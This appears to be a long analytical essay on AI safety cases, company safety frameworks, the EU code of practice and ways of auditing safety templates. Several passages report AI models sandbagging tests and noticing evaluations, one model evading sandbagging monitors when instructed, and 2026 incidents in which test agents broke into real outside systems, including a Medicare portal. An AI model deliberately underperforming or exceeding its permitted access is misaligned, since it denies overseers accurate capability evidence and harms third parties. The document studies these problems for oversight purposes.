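In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", as a hypothetical problem. They thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it, and that it was less relevant to a safety case concerned only with human misuse. They still included a place for it in their template.

Suppose that a model without the dangerous capability always gets a low score. A model that has the capability can also get one, with probability

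P(low score | capable) = s + (1 − s) × u

where s is the chance that the model recognizes the test and underperforms, and u is the chance that the evaluators otherwise fail to bring out what it can do. With invented numbers, let u be 10%. If s is zero, a low score is ten times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, and it raises a reader's confidence in the inability claim from 80% to about 98%. If s is 30%, the probability above becomes 37%, the ratio drops to 2.7, and the reader should be only about 92% confident. In terms of the remaining doubt, the reader has gone from one chance in 41 of being wrong to one in 12. The tasks, the threshold, the score and every sentence of the completed template are the same in both cases.

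The size of s for current models is unknown, but models clearly notice tests more often than they used to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra in six simulated settings, and OpenAI published the findings in the model's system card. In 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In reruns of OpenAI employees' ordinary coding tasks, the model showed this awareness 9.6% of the time, so it sometimes mistakes everyday work for a test.

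Apollo's rates could be different on a hacking exercise, because Apollo was looking for deception rather than measuring skills. A model that recognizes a test may still try its best. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behavior. OpenAI has more direct evidence about sandbagging. It instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and found that the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it chose to in any real test. OpenAI also pointed out that someone who sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate failure from lack of ability.

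A template could include a blank for how often the model recognized that it was being tested, but one number would not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring test recognition in open-weight models and found that the results were barely correlated. Someone filling in the template could therefore report whichever measure came out lowest. Fine-tuning, which Goemans and colleagues proposed as evidence against sandbagging, is more useful because training on good examples may bring out a skill that the model was withholding. But they acknowledged that it can fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model.

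Another response is to stop depending on the measurement. In a worked example about an AI coding agent, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that if a model can underperform on purpose, every statement about its capability "carries an unmeasurable error". The example's safety case therefore relies on checks of the code the agent produces and on physical safeguards that work however capable the agent is. This is sensible, but it replaces the inability argument instead of repairing it.

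### The developer's motive

Evaluators, as well as models, can make a test understate what a model can do. Barrett and colleagues use a distinction from psychology between reasoning toward an accurate answer and reasoning toward a particular one. They argue that a company writing a safety case for its own model is at risk of the second kind, because it wants to show that the model is safe. Confirmation bias could lead it to choose test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous skill. This can happen without dishonesty, since an evaluator who sincerely believes that the model can't hack will find a hard exercise reasonable. Barrett and colleagues also warn of circular evidence, such as a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question.

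They don't show that this has happened at any AI company. They tried to estimate how likely eight doubts about the cyber template were to hold by asking 50 simulated experts, all copies of the small language model GPT-4o-mini. The estimates were 66% for evaluators choosing tasks under pressure and 19%, the lowest of the eight, for models scheming to get past fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar estimates, which shows only that the model was consistent. The figures are weak evidence about companies or newer models.

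They propose giving other people the job of finding flaws, as a court hears a prosecutor as well as a defense lawyer. The motive exists with or without a template, but the template affects which choices it can influence. If outsiders have already fixed the tasks and the threshold, the developer has fewer choices to skew. If the template leaves those blank, the developer makes the most important choices itself, and the document still looks standard.

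### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases have a more basic problem than bias, because AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In other industries, a safety case grows with the system, from the first design decisions until the system goes out of use. In AI, the argument usually begins when the model is finished, and is essentially that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of how engineers designed it, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument. They warn that AI safety cases could inadvertently become what Haddon-Cave called paper safety.

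Inability arguments are especially open to this objection, because developers don't usually design the inability. The model happens to lack a skill that the next model may have. A developer that had removed dangerous material from the training data would have a reason to expect the inability, as well as a test result consistent with it. It would still need to test the trained model because, as Lee and colleagues explain, developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

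Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in the cyber template. Its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack has evidence directly beneath it, with no argument connecting the two. The evidence consists of monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline. These measures concern how the company would respond to a new kind of attack and do not show that the model could not help someone carry one out, so this half of the template is not really an inability argument. Writing out the missing reasoning would probably have exposed the problem.

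Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to turning templates into rules. They present it as the view of safety engineers that safety cases are flexible documents, "not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules". Yet Wassyng and colleagues, who are safety engineers, proposed almost exactly that kind of template for medical devices. Feakins and colleagues also put a reassuring claim at the top of their own example, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and support it with published research instead of evidence from one real system. The example covers more of a model's life than the cyber template, but it invites confirmation in the same way.

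They concede that the researchers they criticize run rigorous tests and so are plainly not trying to produce documents that merely confirm safety.

### What outsiders did with a published safety case

Goemans and colleagues say that even an imperfect safety case makes people reason more rigorously, and that writing the reasoning out reveals where they disagree. Barrett and colleagues add that a standard format is easier for outsiders to assess. The best evidence for this defense comes from a safety case Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is an inability argument about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

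Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the document, with little help from DeepMind. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, disputed the capability that the harm was supposed to require. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and so a model would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers answered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. That took no stealth, only access to the right system and a failure of the usual checks. (Their other example, a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012, cost about $460 million, less than half the $1 billion at which they had themselves set severe financial harm.)

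They also judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, defined "severe harm", or said whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

This is real scrutiny, and the layout helped by separating out the doubtful claim about human employees, so a critic could attack it directly. It is harder to tell how much the structure contributed and how much the decision to publish did. Bloomfield helped to invent the review method, the team had no unstructured document for comparison, and some of its complaints were about notation. With only one safety case, the reviewers could not test whether a shared format makes companies easier to compare. They also could not tell whether DeepMind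 had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

### How AI differs from pumps and aircraft

FDA reviewers can check a pump manufacturer's claims against hospitals' complaints about its earlier pumps. Reviewers of AI models have far less history to use, and it may not be relevant. In a hypothetical example from Barrett and colleagues, an author argues that a new kind of AI-assisted attack would not cost more than $1 billion in its first week because no new kind of attack ever has. But the earlier attackers did not have the model. GS Yuasa made a similar mistake when it used the clean record of industrial batteries to predict failures in flight, although it had data on thousands of batteries.

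AI systems also change faster than anyone can rewrite a long document. Aircraft software stays the same after certification unless someone applies to change it. A company can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools within weeks, and a business that builds on another company's model may not learn of an update. Inability claims are particularly fragile because a new tool can supply the missing skill without any change to the model. Lee and colleagues found that no more than a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring after release. Their own templates usefully require the author to state what changes would make a new assessment necessary.

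The FDA could give pump manufacturers a list of 56 hazards and ask them to look for more. AI has no agreed list, and researchers disagree on how bad a harm must be to count. One influential framework sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case chose $1 billion, or between 100 and 1,000 deaths. DeepMind has written that society should decide the question. A template's author has to choose a threshold, and every company that uses the template will then share that choice and whatever it leaves out.

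The last difference is that AI companies work hard to make their models better at programming, planning and understanding their own situation, which are among the abilities a model must lack for an inability argument to hold. This has no close parallel among pumps or batteries; pump manufacturers, for example, don't try to make their pumps better at delivering an overdose. The reviewers called these improvements in AI models a fundamental concern about DeepMind's safety case and recommended that it include an argument about what observed behavior would invalidate it.

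## The published safety frameworks of AI companies

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches them. Unlike a safety case, which covers one model, a framework is written once and applied to every new model, so if it leaves out a danger, nobody has to test for it.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower.

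### Nine common parts

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks: capability thresholds, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safeguards on released models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests, a testing schedule, oversight, and a process for updates. Counting METR's entries by company gives these totals.

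| Company | Elements present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, full capabilities |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, full capabilities, schedule |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full capabilities |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full capabilities, schedule |
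| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, both halting conditions, full capabilities, schedule |

All twelve companies describe safeguards, oversight and updates, which they can do without promising to act on any particular test result. The rarest commitment, made by only seven, is to bring out a model's full capabilities. Magic and xAI set thresholds without this commitment, and METR notes that both rely heavily on benchmark scores. A model can easily score below a threshold if the company has not committed to trying for a high score.

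These totals count the elements present without measuring their quality. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has as many elements as Anthropic, but one of its thresholds is that a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which is so broad that a search engine might meet it. Elsewhere G42 is more precise and refers to helping someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon.

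Microsoft rates a model's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "Low" if the model does not respond to questions about attacks with these weapons or gives only public information. A dangerous model could be rated "Low" because it refuses to answer. This mistakes refusal for inability, as does one of the reusable modules by Lee and colleagues. Microsoft has also promised to bring out a model's full capabilities, which should prevent the mistake if its evaluators test a version that doesn't refuse.

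### How a threshold can move without an edit

Most companies define the biological threshold by how much a model helps someone, so the result depends on the help that person already had. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which could let a model pass because a rival's model already gives the same help.

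Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of models raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by five percentage points, and that the threshold is a rise of 15 points. If evaluators measure the rise from 2021, the third generation reaches the threshold. If they compare each model only with the one before, no generation reaches it, even though the danger keeps growing and the framework's wording stays the same.

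*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the wording more closely than METR's count does. It grades twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of the 780 grades comes with quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements, so readers can check it against the company's own words.

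This grading is a good way to compare promises, but a company could raise its grade by adopting the suggested wording without testing any model differently. A weighted total can also hide the absence of something essential, as Graydon and Holloway found with some methods for calculating confidence in a safety case.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

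The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties themselves since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A package of amendments postponed many of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems until at least December 2027, but the National Law Review reported that it left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

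Under the safety chapter, every signatory must have a framework and analyze four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The fourth risk, manipulation, was new to most companies. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation or persuasion among their risks. Signatories must also search for risks beyond these four and run open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behavior.

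For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable "tiers" of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests have understated what the model can do. The chapter doesn't specify where to set the tiers, so the company makes the most important choice itself, as it would with a safety case template that left the tasks and threshold open.

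The rule about an unreached tier also requires companies to keep writing new tiers as their models improve. Adding a higher tier is a sensible precaution, but raising an existing tier just before a model reaches it would defeat the purpose. The two changes can look alike in a new edition. The chapter requires a log of what changed and why, so the AI Office can tell them apart. The public may not be able to, because companies need only publish a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

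Before releasing a model, the company must also send the AI Office a report, parts of which would be hard to fill with boilerplate. The company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Because the samples are random, the company has much less control over how flattering they are than it has with a summary of its tests.

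METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the chapter into a public-domain template that companies can copy, with sample wording and placeholders. Some of its thresholds are more exact than those the companies wrote. For instance, a model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If a model reaches another tier, for automating AI research, the company must write a safety case and have a third party approve it.

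A company that copied this text might well improve its framework. But METR warns in a bracketed note that the sample safeguards may not be enough for their tiers, and a company would delete that note when it filled in the form. METR also left the tier for manipulation blank. Most companies had the least experience with that risk, so they would have needed an example there most.

### Relying on an earlier model

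Signatories can skip some of the work if they judge a new model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the chapter calls the safe reference model. They judge each risk separately, and three conditions must hold. The signatory must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

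A company that meets these conditions does not have to have outside evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to study the risk afterwards. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the updates that the chapter otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models. It must still justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

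This resembles the US procedure for infusion pumps, in which a manufacturer shows that a new pump is as safe as one already on sale. It has a similar weakness, because a model that was on the market before the chapter came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the chapter's assessment. The company only has to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable, and it may lack such grounds because nobody has examined the model closely.

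The exemption should matter less for a company's most capable new models, which will usually outscore any reference model. It suits smaller and cheaper models, for which a full assessment might be wasteful. The greater danger is that a model recognizes the benchmarks and deliberately underperforms. It could look no more capable than its predecessor, and the company could then skip the outside evaluators who might have noticed. The chapter requires companies to use the best available methods to minimize this kind of deception, but it remains hard to detect.

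If the reference model later turns out to be unsuitable, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

### California's law and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The passage METR quotes requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds, as in Europe.

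Publishing safety frameworks lets outsiders compare companies, and a legal duty to comply gives a framework more force than a voluntary promise. But the duty also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to stop training at a particular score. A law that punishes broken promises may therefore lead companies to make vaguer ones, unless it also requires them to be specific.

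The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI, is shorter and weaker. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for each company to have four layers: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

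The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also sums up its terms as "police yourselves". The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to the deadlines below.

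| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of their own, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

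The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would presumably use. An early start could help if the auditor presses for demanding standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards may be reluctant to find fault with them later.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has an interest in strict rules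 about who can provide them.

The European chapter is stricter on this point. An independent evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk and no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. However, a company that looks early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one may go ahead without one, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty.

### When a framework changed what a company did

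There is good evidence that thresholds can affect decisions. In METR's account, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, which put it at the "medium" level of risk. OpenAI later judged that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. By August 2025 OpenAI had decided that ChatGPT Agent might have reached its threshold for biological risk, and had added safeguards. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4, and Google for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

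None of the three companies waited for proof that its model was dangerous. METR's example framework is similarly cautious. It presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well as these three models on biological benchmarks, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. Managers of the space shuttle Columbia, by contrast, had required proof that the shuttle was unsafe.

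A more recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes requires safeguards for such a model even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

In all four cases the company added safeguards and released the model, so the cases are evidence that a framework can lead to extra protection, but not that it can stop a release. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development, but none of these cases tested those conditions. The companies might have added some of the safeguards without a written threshold. But a published threshold makes a high score awkward to ignore, and three competitors acted on similar thresholds at about the same time.

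### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models at several of these companies broke into real computer systems without anyone intending it. Outsiders can check whether the companies had named this danger in their frameworks beforehand.

Anthropic reported four such cases between July and September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

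By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The table lists incidents at four companies alongside the risks METR found in their frameworks in December 2025.

| Company | Risks in its framework | Incidents in 2026 |
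|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations | Models broke into outside systems during four tests |
| Google DeepMind | The same kinds of weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Gemini entered real companies' systems during tests |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | A model entered another company's systems during a test |
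| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | An agent breached the Medicare portal |

Every framework listed the ability to carry out cyberattacks as dangerous. METR describes the usual threat as a model that helps malicious people to attack, but in Anthropic's cases the only people involved were trying to test the model safely. Only Google DeepMind also listed misalignment, which is closer to what Anthropic found, and Google DeepMind still had incidents of its own.

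Thresholds based on capability are poorly suited to this danger because they apply to what a model can do, while Anthropic's finding of recklessness concerns what a model tends to do. The European chapter also requires companies to define their tiers by capability, though they may add tendencies. But its list of possible sources of risk includes misalignment with human intent and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. A signatory that worked through that list in 2025 would therefore have had a reason to consider the danger a year before the incidents, but no obligation to set a threshold for it.

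A term like "loss of control" in a framework is weak evidence that the company foresaw a particular accident, because a reader can stretch the term afterward to cover almost anything. Stronger evidence would be a required check that would have failed before the accident. For Anthropic's tests, that could have been a check that the test computers had no route to the internet.

None of METR's nine common elements includes such a check. They treat testing as a way to gather evidence about danger, but in this case the tests themselves were dangerous. The European chapter comes closer because it requires companies to isolate models in "sandboxes". But the stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, and a model can break into somebody else's system without moving its own weights.

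A company may also address these problems in other policies, so their absence from its framework does not prove that nobody had thought of them. Outsiders know about the incidents largely because the companies disclosed them.

They did not always do so quickly. The Australian government learned of the June breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Under the European chapter, a company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under the AI Act, so the rule would not by itself have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

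Under the White House accord, companies should make sure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino points out that this wording followed disclosures from three of the companies that signed it.

### A floor or a form

Supporters think standardization sets a minimum for all the companies. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code turns the AI Act's broad requirements into concrete standards that will probably shift companies toward safer practices. The rule on manipulation supports this, because it required signatories to analyze a risk that most frameworks had left out. Common headings also make weak entries easier to find, such as those of the five companies that, unlike the other seven, do not commit to full testing.

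Critics could reply that the companies had a large part in setting the minimum standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation uses company frameworks as a source and point of reference. The European chapter defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as best at the time. It often asks instead for the "state of the art", which has to go beyond best practice, but then someone at the AI Office must know the research well enough to tell when a company has fallen behind.

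Whether auditors judge the substance will depend largely on what they are asked to check. Railway auditors checked whether a company was following its safety case, but seldom whether the safety case was any good. California requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, which invites the same narrow check. The European chapter requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, both whether they have followed their framework and whether it is adequate for the models they are building and expect to build over the next 12 months. But signatories carry out this assessment themselves.

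The accord's wording is promising because the outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work. An auditor could take that literally and try to get a model out of its test environment. But an auditor could also read the policy on test environments, confirm that a manager had signed it, and report that the control was in place. Either approach would meet the December deadline, but only the first would be likely to discover a test computer connected to the internet.

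## How to detect a template that no longer tests anything

A completed template can look the same whether or not it would have stopped a dangerous system. To tell the difference, an auditor needs information the document usually leaves out, such as earlier drafts, failed tests, other companies' safety cases, or the opinion of someone who has not seen the author's answers. The checks below use this information. Most of them are based on failures they would have exposed, but few people have tried them on real safety cases, so nobody knows how often they would be wrong.

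### Copied answers and open hazards

The easiest check is to measure how much of a safety case's text its author took from elsewhere. Software can split two documents into short runs of words, then divide the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. The result is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts that share no runs.

As with the oil companies' spill plans, matches matter in the answers that depend on the system. Suppose two manufacturers use the same pump template, which has 40 blanks for hazards, failure rates and operating limits. Documents that are 85% alike are little cause for worry if all 40 answers differ. But if 36 of the answers are the same, at least one manufacturer probably did not analyze its own pump, even if the documents are only 60% alike overall.

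A quicker sign is leftover content, such as another product's name, a withdrawn standard, or a hazard that cannot occur, like the oil companies' walruses. But a copied answer may be correct, and a language model can reword one so that software can't detect the copying. An auditor can make cheating harder by removing the names from several completed safety cases and asking an engineer who works on one of the systems to pick out the right one. If the engineer can't, the document contains little about that system.

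An auditor can count the hazards still open at sign-off to see whether acceptance depends on what the safety case contains. This requires the hazard log from the day of acceptance, sorted by each hazard's worst outcome, since one unresolved fire hazard matters more than thirty unresolved trip hazards. The Nimrod safety case would have failed this check because 40% of its hazards were still open at handover.

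It might have passed a few months later, after the team had rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". The auditor should therefore look at hazards closed shortly before sign-off and check whether each closure followed a new test or design change, or only a new rating. A low count can also mislead because a careful team records more doubts than a careless one, and people will stop opening entries if managers reward low counts.

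Earlier drafts can show that a concern has disappeared, as training and workplace safety did during the risk workshops for the Australian insulation program. Rae and Alexander suggest calling this "retrograde probative amnesia". An auditor can compare the first list of hazards with the last and ask the reason for each deletion.

### What changed, and when

Safety work that looks for problems should sometimes find one. Rae and Alexander ask how often ordinary safety work changes anything. A company can answer that question for its safety cases by recording what each one altered, such as a component, an operating limit or a release date.

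A single safety case that led to no changes is weak evidence that the template has stopped testing anything, because the system may have been sound. A long run of them is stronger evidence. If one system in five has a fault that the work ought to find, the chance that 20 systems in a row have none is about 1% (0.8²⁰). The record of changes can still mislead, because a team can take credit for changes it would have made anyway, or may have fixed problems so early that little was left to change when it wrote the safety case. The auditor should therefore ask for the document in which each problem first appeared.

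It also matters when the acceptance criteria were set. Rae and Alexander found people repeating a test until it gave a good result, changing the analysis, or deciding after a bad result that it was good enough. Repetition alone can make an unsafe system likely to pass. If the system passes a test 30% of the time, and the team may try four times and report only a success, it passes 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

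To prevent this, the company can give its criteria to the reviewer before testing starts and keep a log of every run, including abandoned ones. The reviewer can then check that the criteria predate the runs. Criteria set early can still be lenient, because manufacturers know what their current products can pass.

Sometimes the test is at fault. During Columbia's last flight, the software that engineers used to assess the foam strike predicted dangerous damage. They believed it exaggerated, and their doubts had some basis, since they were using it far outside the conditions in which anyone had checked it. They then replaced its answer with a more comfortable judgment of their own. A ban on revising criteria would force people to accept results from broken equipment. It would be better to keep the original result in the safety case and have someone outside the project approve the revision.

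### Doing part of the work again

A second team can redo a sample of the analysis. Someone else should choose the sample at random after the first team has finished. The second team should receive the system's design and the raw evidence but not the completed template. If it finds hazards that the first team missed, the template did not make the first team search thoroughly.

Two independent reviews also give a rough estimate of what both missed. If reviewer A finds n₁ flaws, reviewer B finds n₂, and m of them are the same, then B found a fraction m/n₁ of A's flaws. If B found the same fraction of all the flaws, the total is

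N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, the reviewers found 15 and 18 flaws in the first airspace safety case, with at most four in common. The formula gives an estimated total of at least 67 flaws, more than twice the 29 they found between them. In the second case, they found 10 and 8 flaws, with four in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 20, and they found 14 between them.

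The higher figure is very uncertain because the shared flaws were all of one type, and without that type the formula gives no answer. The formula also assumes that reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same training tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A small overlap is therefore strong evidence that many flaws remain unfound, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few do.

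### Planting flaws

Someone outside the review team can also put known flaws into a copy of a safety case and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose they find 4 of 10 planted flaws, along with 12 real ones. If they found the same share of both kinds, then

real flaws = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

and they missed 18. This holds only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted flaws are twice as easy, the reviewers found only 20% of the real ones, so there are 60 and they missed 48.

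A mixture of easy and hard flaws can hide the most important result. The same totals might look like this:

| | Planted | Planted flaws found | Real flaws found | Estimated real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated evidence | 5 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Missing hazards | 5 | 0 | 0 | No estimate possible |
| Both types together | 10 | 4 | 12 | 30 |

These reviewers are good at checking references and may be unable to notice a missing hazard. The combined estimate of 30 means little, because the test doesn't measure how many hazards are missing. Whoever plants the flaws should therefore include several of each type: deleted hazards, test results from an earlier version, thresholds lowered after testing, and evidence that supports a different claim.

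Ten planted flaws also give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find four of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so the number of real flaws could be anywhere from 16 to 98. Planting more flaws narrows the range but makes the document read strangely, so it is better to spread them over several safety cases. The reviewers should not know which copies contain planted flaws, and someone must make sure that no altered copy reaches the people who decide on approval.

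The same method can estimate how strongly an approval indicates safety. Suppose reviewers receive 20 sound safety cases and 20 with a serious planted flaw, and approve 18 of the sound ones and 15 of the flawed ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, so their approval is weak evidence of safety. This measures only the reviewers, and if a real system were unsafe, the author might have been unable to complete the template.

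Researchers have tested AI systems that review scientific papers by planting flaws in the papers. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that flaws in a paper's logic had no significant effect on the reviews. Newer models may do better, but a company that wants a model to review its safety cases could first test it the same way.

### Comparing incidents with the hazards listed

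Once a system is in use, assessors can use its incidents and near misses as test cases without having to plant flaws. For each one, they look up the version of the safety case in force at the time and check whether it contained the hazard, the cause and a working control.

Checking only whether the hazard was listed would miss most failures. Rae and Alexander cite an estimate by Barton and Rae that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that safety work could reasonably have identified but did not. In other accidents, the hazard may be listed with far too low a probability, as with the Boeing 787 battery, or with a control that does not exist, as on the Nimrod.

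This check is slow, and it tempts the assessor to stretch vague entries to fit the event. One precaution is to give the assessor several unlabelled hazard lists, including some from unrelated systems. If the assessor judges that most of them cover the incident, the entries are too vague to count as predictions.

### Building doubt into the argument

All these checks come after the author has finished. Other methods make doubt part of the writing by using defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken part of a safety case if they were true. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning that means the claim could be false even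 if everything offered in its support is true.

A safety case might claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for an eight-minute flight. Strong wind might drain it faster than expected (rebutting), the battery monitor might be out of calibration (undermining), or the only evidence might be two one-minute flights (undercutting). These examples are adapted from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, changes in the operating environment and weak evidence. Reviewers can use the taxonomy as a checklist, but it draws on only six safety arguments from ten papers, and Gohar and colleagues warn that relying on past cases may reinforce familiar patterns and miss new dangers.

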